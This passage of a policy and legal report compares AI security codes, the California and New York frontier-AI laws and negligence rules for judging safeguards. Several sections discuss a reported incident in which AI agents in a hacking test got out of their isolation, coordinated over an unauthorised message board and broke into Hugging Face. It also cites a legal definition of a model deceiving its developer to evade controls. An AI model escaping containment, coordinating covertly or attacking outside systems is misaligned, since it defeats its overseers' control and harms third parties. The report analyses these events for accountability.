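| Role of RAND's report | Sets the target | One example of relevant guidance |
| What an inspector asks | Does the company meet SL3? | Does its security stop the attackers it named? |

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers must specify the "threat actors" that their measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. But the code doesn't fix how skilled or well funded those attackers are assumed to be, so one company could plan for a gang with $1 million and another for a hacker with $10,000.

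The change lets companies update their goals as the threat changes, whereas RAND's lists of measures are already ageing. A company can also set a goal higher than SL3 for a very dangerous model. However, the companies that would choose a weak goal are the ones that most need a minimum, and the final code relies on the Commission's AI Office to challenge them.

The final code still contains measures that an inspector can check. ASIS International lists several, including a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, controls against copying the weights to unmanaged devices, and regular searches of sensitive sites for unauthorised people or equipment. A company can replace a listed measure if it explains how the replacement achieves the same objective.

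The company puts all this in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, including safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (European Commission, 2025). It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores for itself. A company normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately makes a change that undermines the justification, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

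These provisions come close to covering the three elements of reliability: a defined failure, operating conditions and evidence. But the AI Office receives the report, and the measure gives customers no right to see it, so the retailer would have to ask its vendor for the relevant parts.

The code has limited legal force. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that a company that follows it gets no presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the code could also shape what people worldwide expect from developers of leading models.

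### British and American guidance

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from the design of a system to the disposal of its data, and include modelling threats, securing suppliers, documenting prompts and testing before release. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The Commission requested a different cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, so following EN 304 223 doesn't create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

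The British code and the ETSI standard mostly require activities, such as security testing. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the tests, but the code sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. A small company may find a list of activities more useful than an abstract duty to be secure, since it knows what to do.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation decides which risks matter, measures them and acts on the results, but it sets its own tolerance for risk. The framework therefore helps the retailer structure its decision about wrongful payouts, but does not supply the figure of one a year.

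NIST's planned security overlays are more specific. Each adapts the institute's general catalogue of security controls, which American federal agencies use, to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. As with NIST's existing baselines, assessors could check the controls individually but couldn't calculate a breach rate from them.

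### What the instalment agent's maker must write down

Suppose a vendor sells the instalment agent in the EU and Britain, and wants to satisfy Article 15 and follow the British code. The two texts overlap, but each covers things the other leaves out.

| Subject | Article 15, using the draft cybersecurity standard | British code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The level, the metrics and the circumstances that could change them | Not covered |
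| Accidents | Backup plans and, if the agent keeps learning, controls on feedback loops | Covered only where they affect security |
| Threats | AI-specific weaknesses, the threats that could exploit them and the measures against each | A threat model that the developer revises when the system changes |
| Attack tests | The attacker's assumed knowledge, the results and the criteria for passing | Results of security tests before release |
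| Prompts and models | The parts of the system that need protection | A record of changes, including changes to prompts |
| Updates | Tests at set points in the system's life | New security tests for each major update |

For accuracy, the vendor might write: "On 20,000 past applications, the agent refused 3% of customers who later repaid and approved 30% of those who didn't. We tested only applications in English. We expect more errors for people with less than a year of credit history." A buyer can repeat that test on its own records. A declaration of "98% accuracy" would also give a metric and a level, but a buyer could learn very little from it.

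For attacks, the vendor could adapt the retailer's sample requirement for refunds, counting an undeserved credit approval as a successful attack. Neither regime prescribes the testers' skill, their hours or the pass mark, so the vendor has to choose them and explain why they suit a system that lends money.

If the retailer bought an ordinary refund agent and turned it into a credit assessor, it would take on the provider's duties under the AI Act. The contract should therefore state the purposes for which the vendor tested the agent, so that both sides know when a new use falls outside them.

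### Frontier-AI laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, but it forbids materially false statements about whether a developer follows its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

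The strength of this duty depends on how specific the company's framework is. The state has a fairly simple case against a company that promises to withstand a named attacker and doesn't build the defences, but if the company promises "industry-leading" security, the state would first have to establish what that means.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The duty therefore doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even though the danger from a stolen model may lie mostly in the future.

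The break-in at Hugging Face may not count either. Nobody is known to have been injured. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and they used a message board that nobody had authorised. Lawyers could argue about whether using the board was deception and whether the test was designed to bring it out.

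New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline means the state is warned sooner, but a report filed within three days may leave out most of the harm, as Fireworks' changing account of its breach illustrates.

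### Judging safeguards after the event

Under liability law, courts and tribunals decide whether precautions were adequate only after something has gone wrong. When the Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay its bereaved customer, it found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The airline was liable for a single wrong answer, however accurate the chatbot was otherwise.

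The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim compensation for injury, property damage or data loss caused by a defect without proving carelessness. Courts can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, so a breach of Article 15 could help a victim's claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a refund the agent wrongly refused.

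California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit could become an important test of which safeguards count as inadequate.

Courts that judge carelessness usually ask whether someone took reasonable care given what they could have known beforehand. One well-known way to approach this comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

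B < P × L

Here P is best understood as how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. Suppose a break-in would cause $100 million of harm, and stricter isolation of the agents would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. The precaution would have saved an expected $4 million, so it was worth taking. If it had cut the chance only from 1% to 0.2%, the expected saving would have been $800,000, and leaving it out could be reasonable. In these invented examples, the result depends on how likely the attack seemed in advance, so the two sides would dispute that likelihood.

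California has a fairly strong argument that some kind of escape was foreseeable. OpenAI was giving its agents a hacking test, so it knew they would look for weaknesses. It also intended them to work separately, which suggests it saw a reason to keep them apart. The state could argue that a company running such a test should have checked the isolation first and had an alarm that stopped the agents before they attacked someone else.

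OpenAI could reply that a safeguard's failure doesn't prove it was inadequate. The EU's Court of Justice took this view of data breaches. Otherwise, every successful attack would count as proof of carelessness. The company could also argue that a general risk of escape differs from what happened, and that nobody could reasonably have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. Developers need to run dangerous tests to learn what their models can do, and a ruling that punished every accident might lead them to test less.

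That last argument has some force, but it supports testing in a secure environment more than testing in a weak one. The argument about foreseeability is better, though it will be harder to use again, because after July 2026 no developer can plausibly claim it had no reason to expect agents to cooperate in this way.

Following its rivals' practices may not protect OpenAI from liability either. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court might treat voluntary standards such as the European code or NIST's framework as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even though neither is binding in California.

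The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's records from before the test, which might include an estimate of the chance of escape, the results of any trial of the isolation, and the reasons for rejecting stricter controls. Such records can hurt a company if they show that it ignored a known danger, so some lawyers may advise clients to write less down. But a company with no records would struggle to prove that it had considered the risk, and rules such as Article 15 would require it to keep records anyway.
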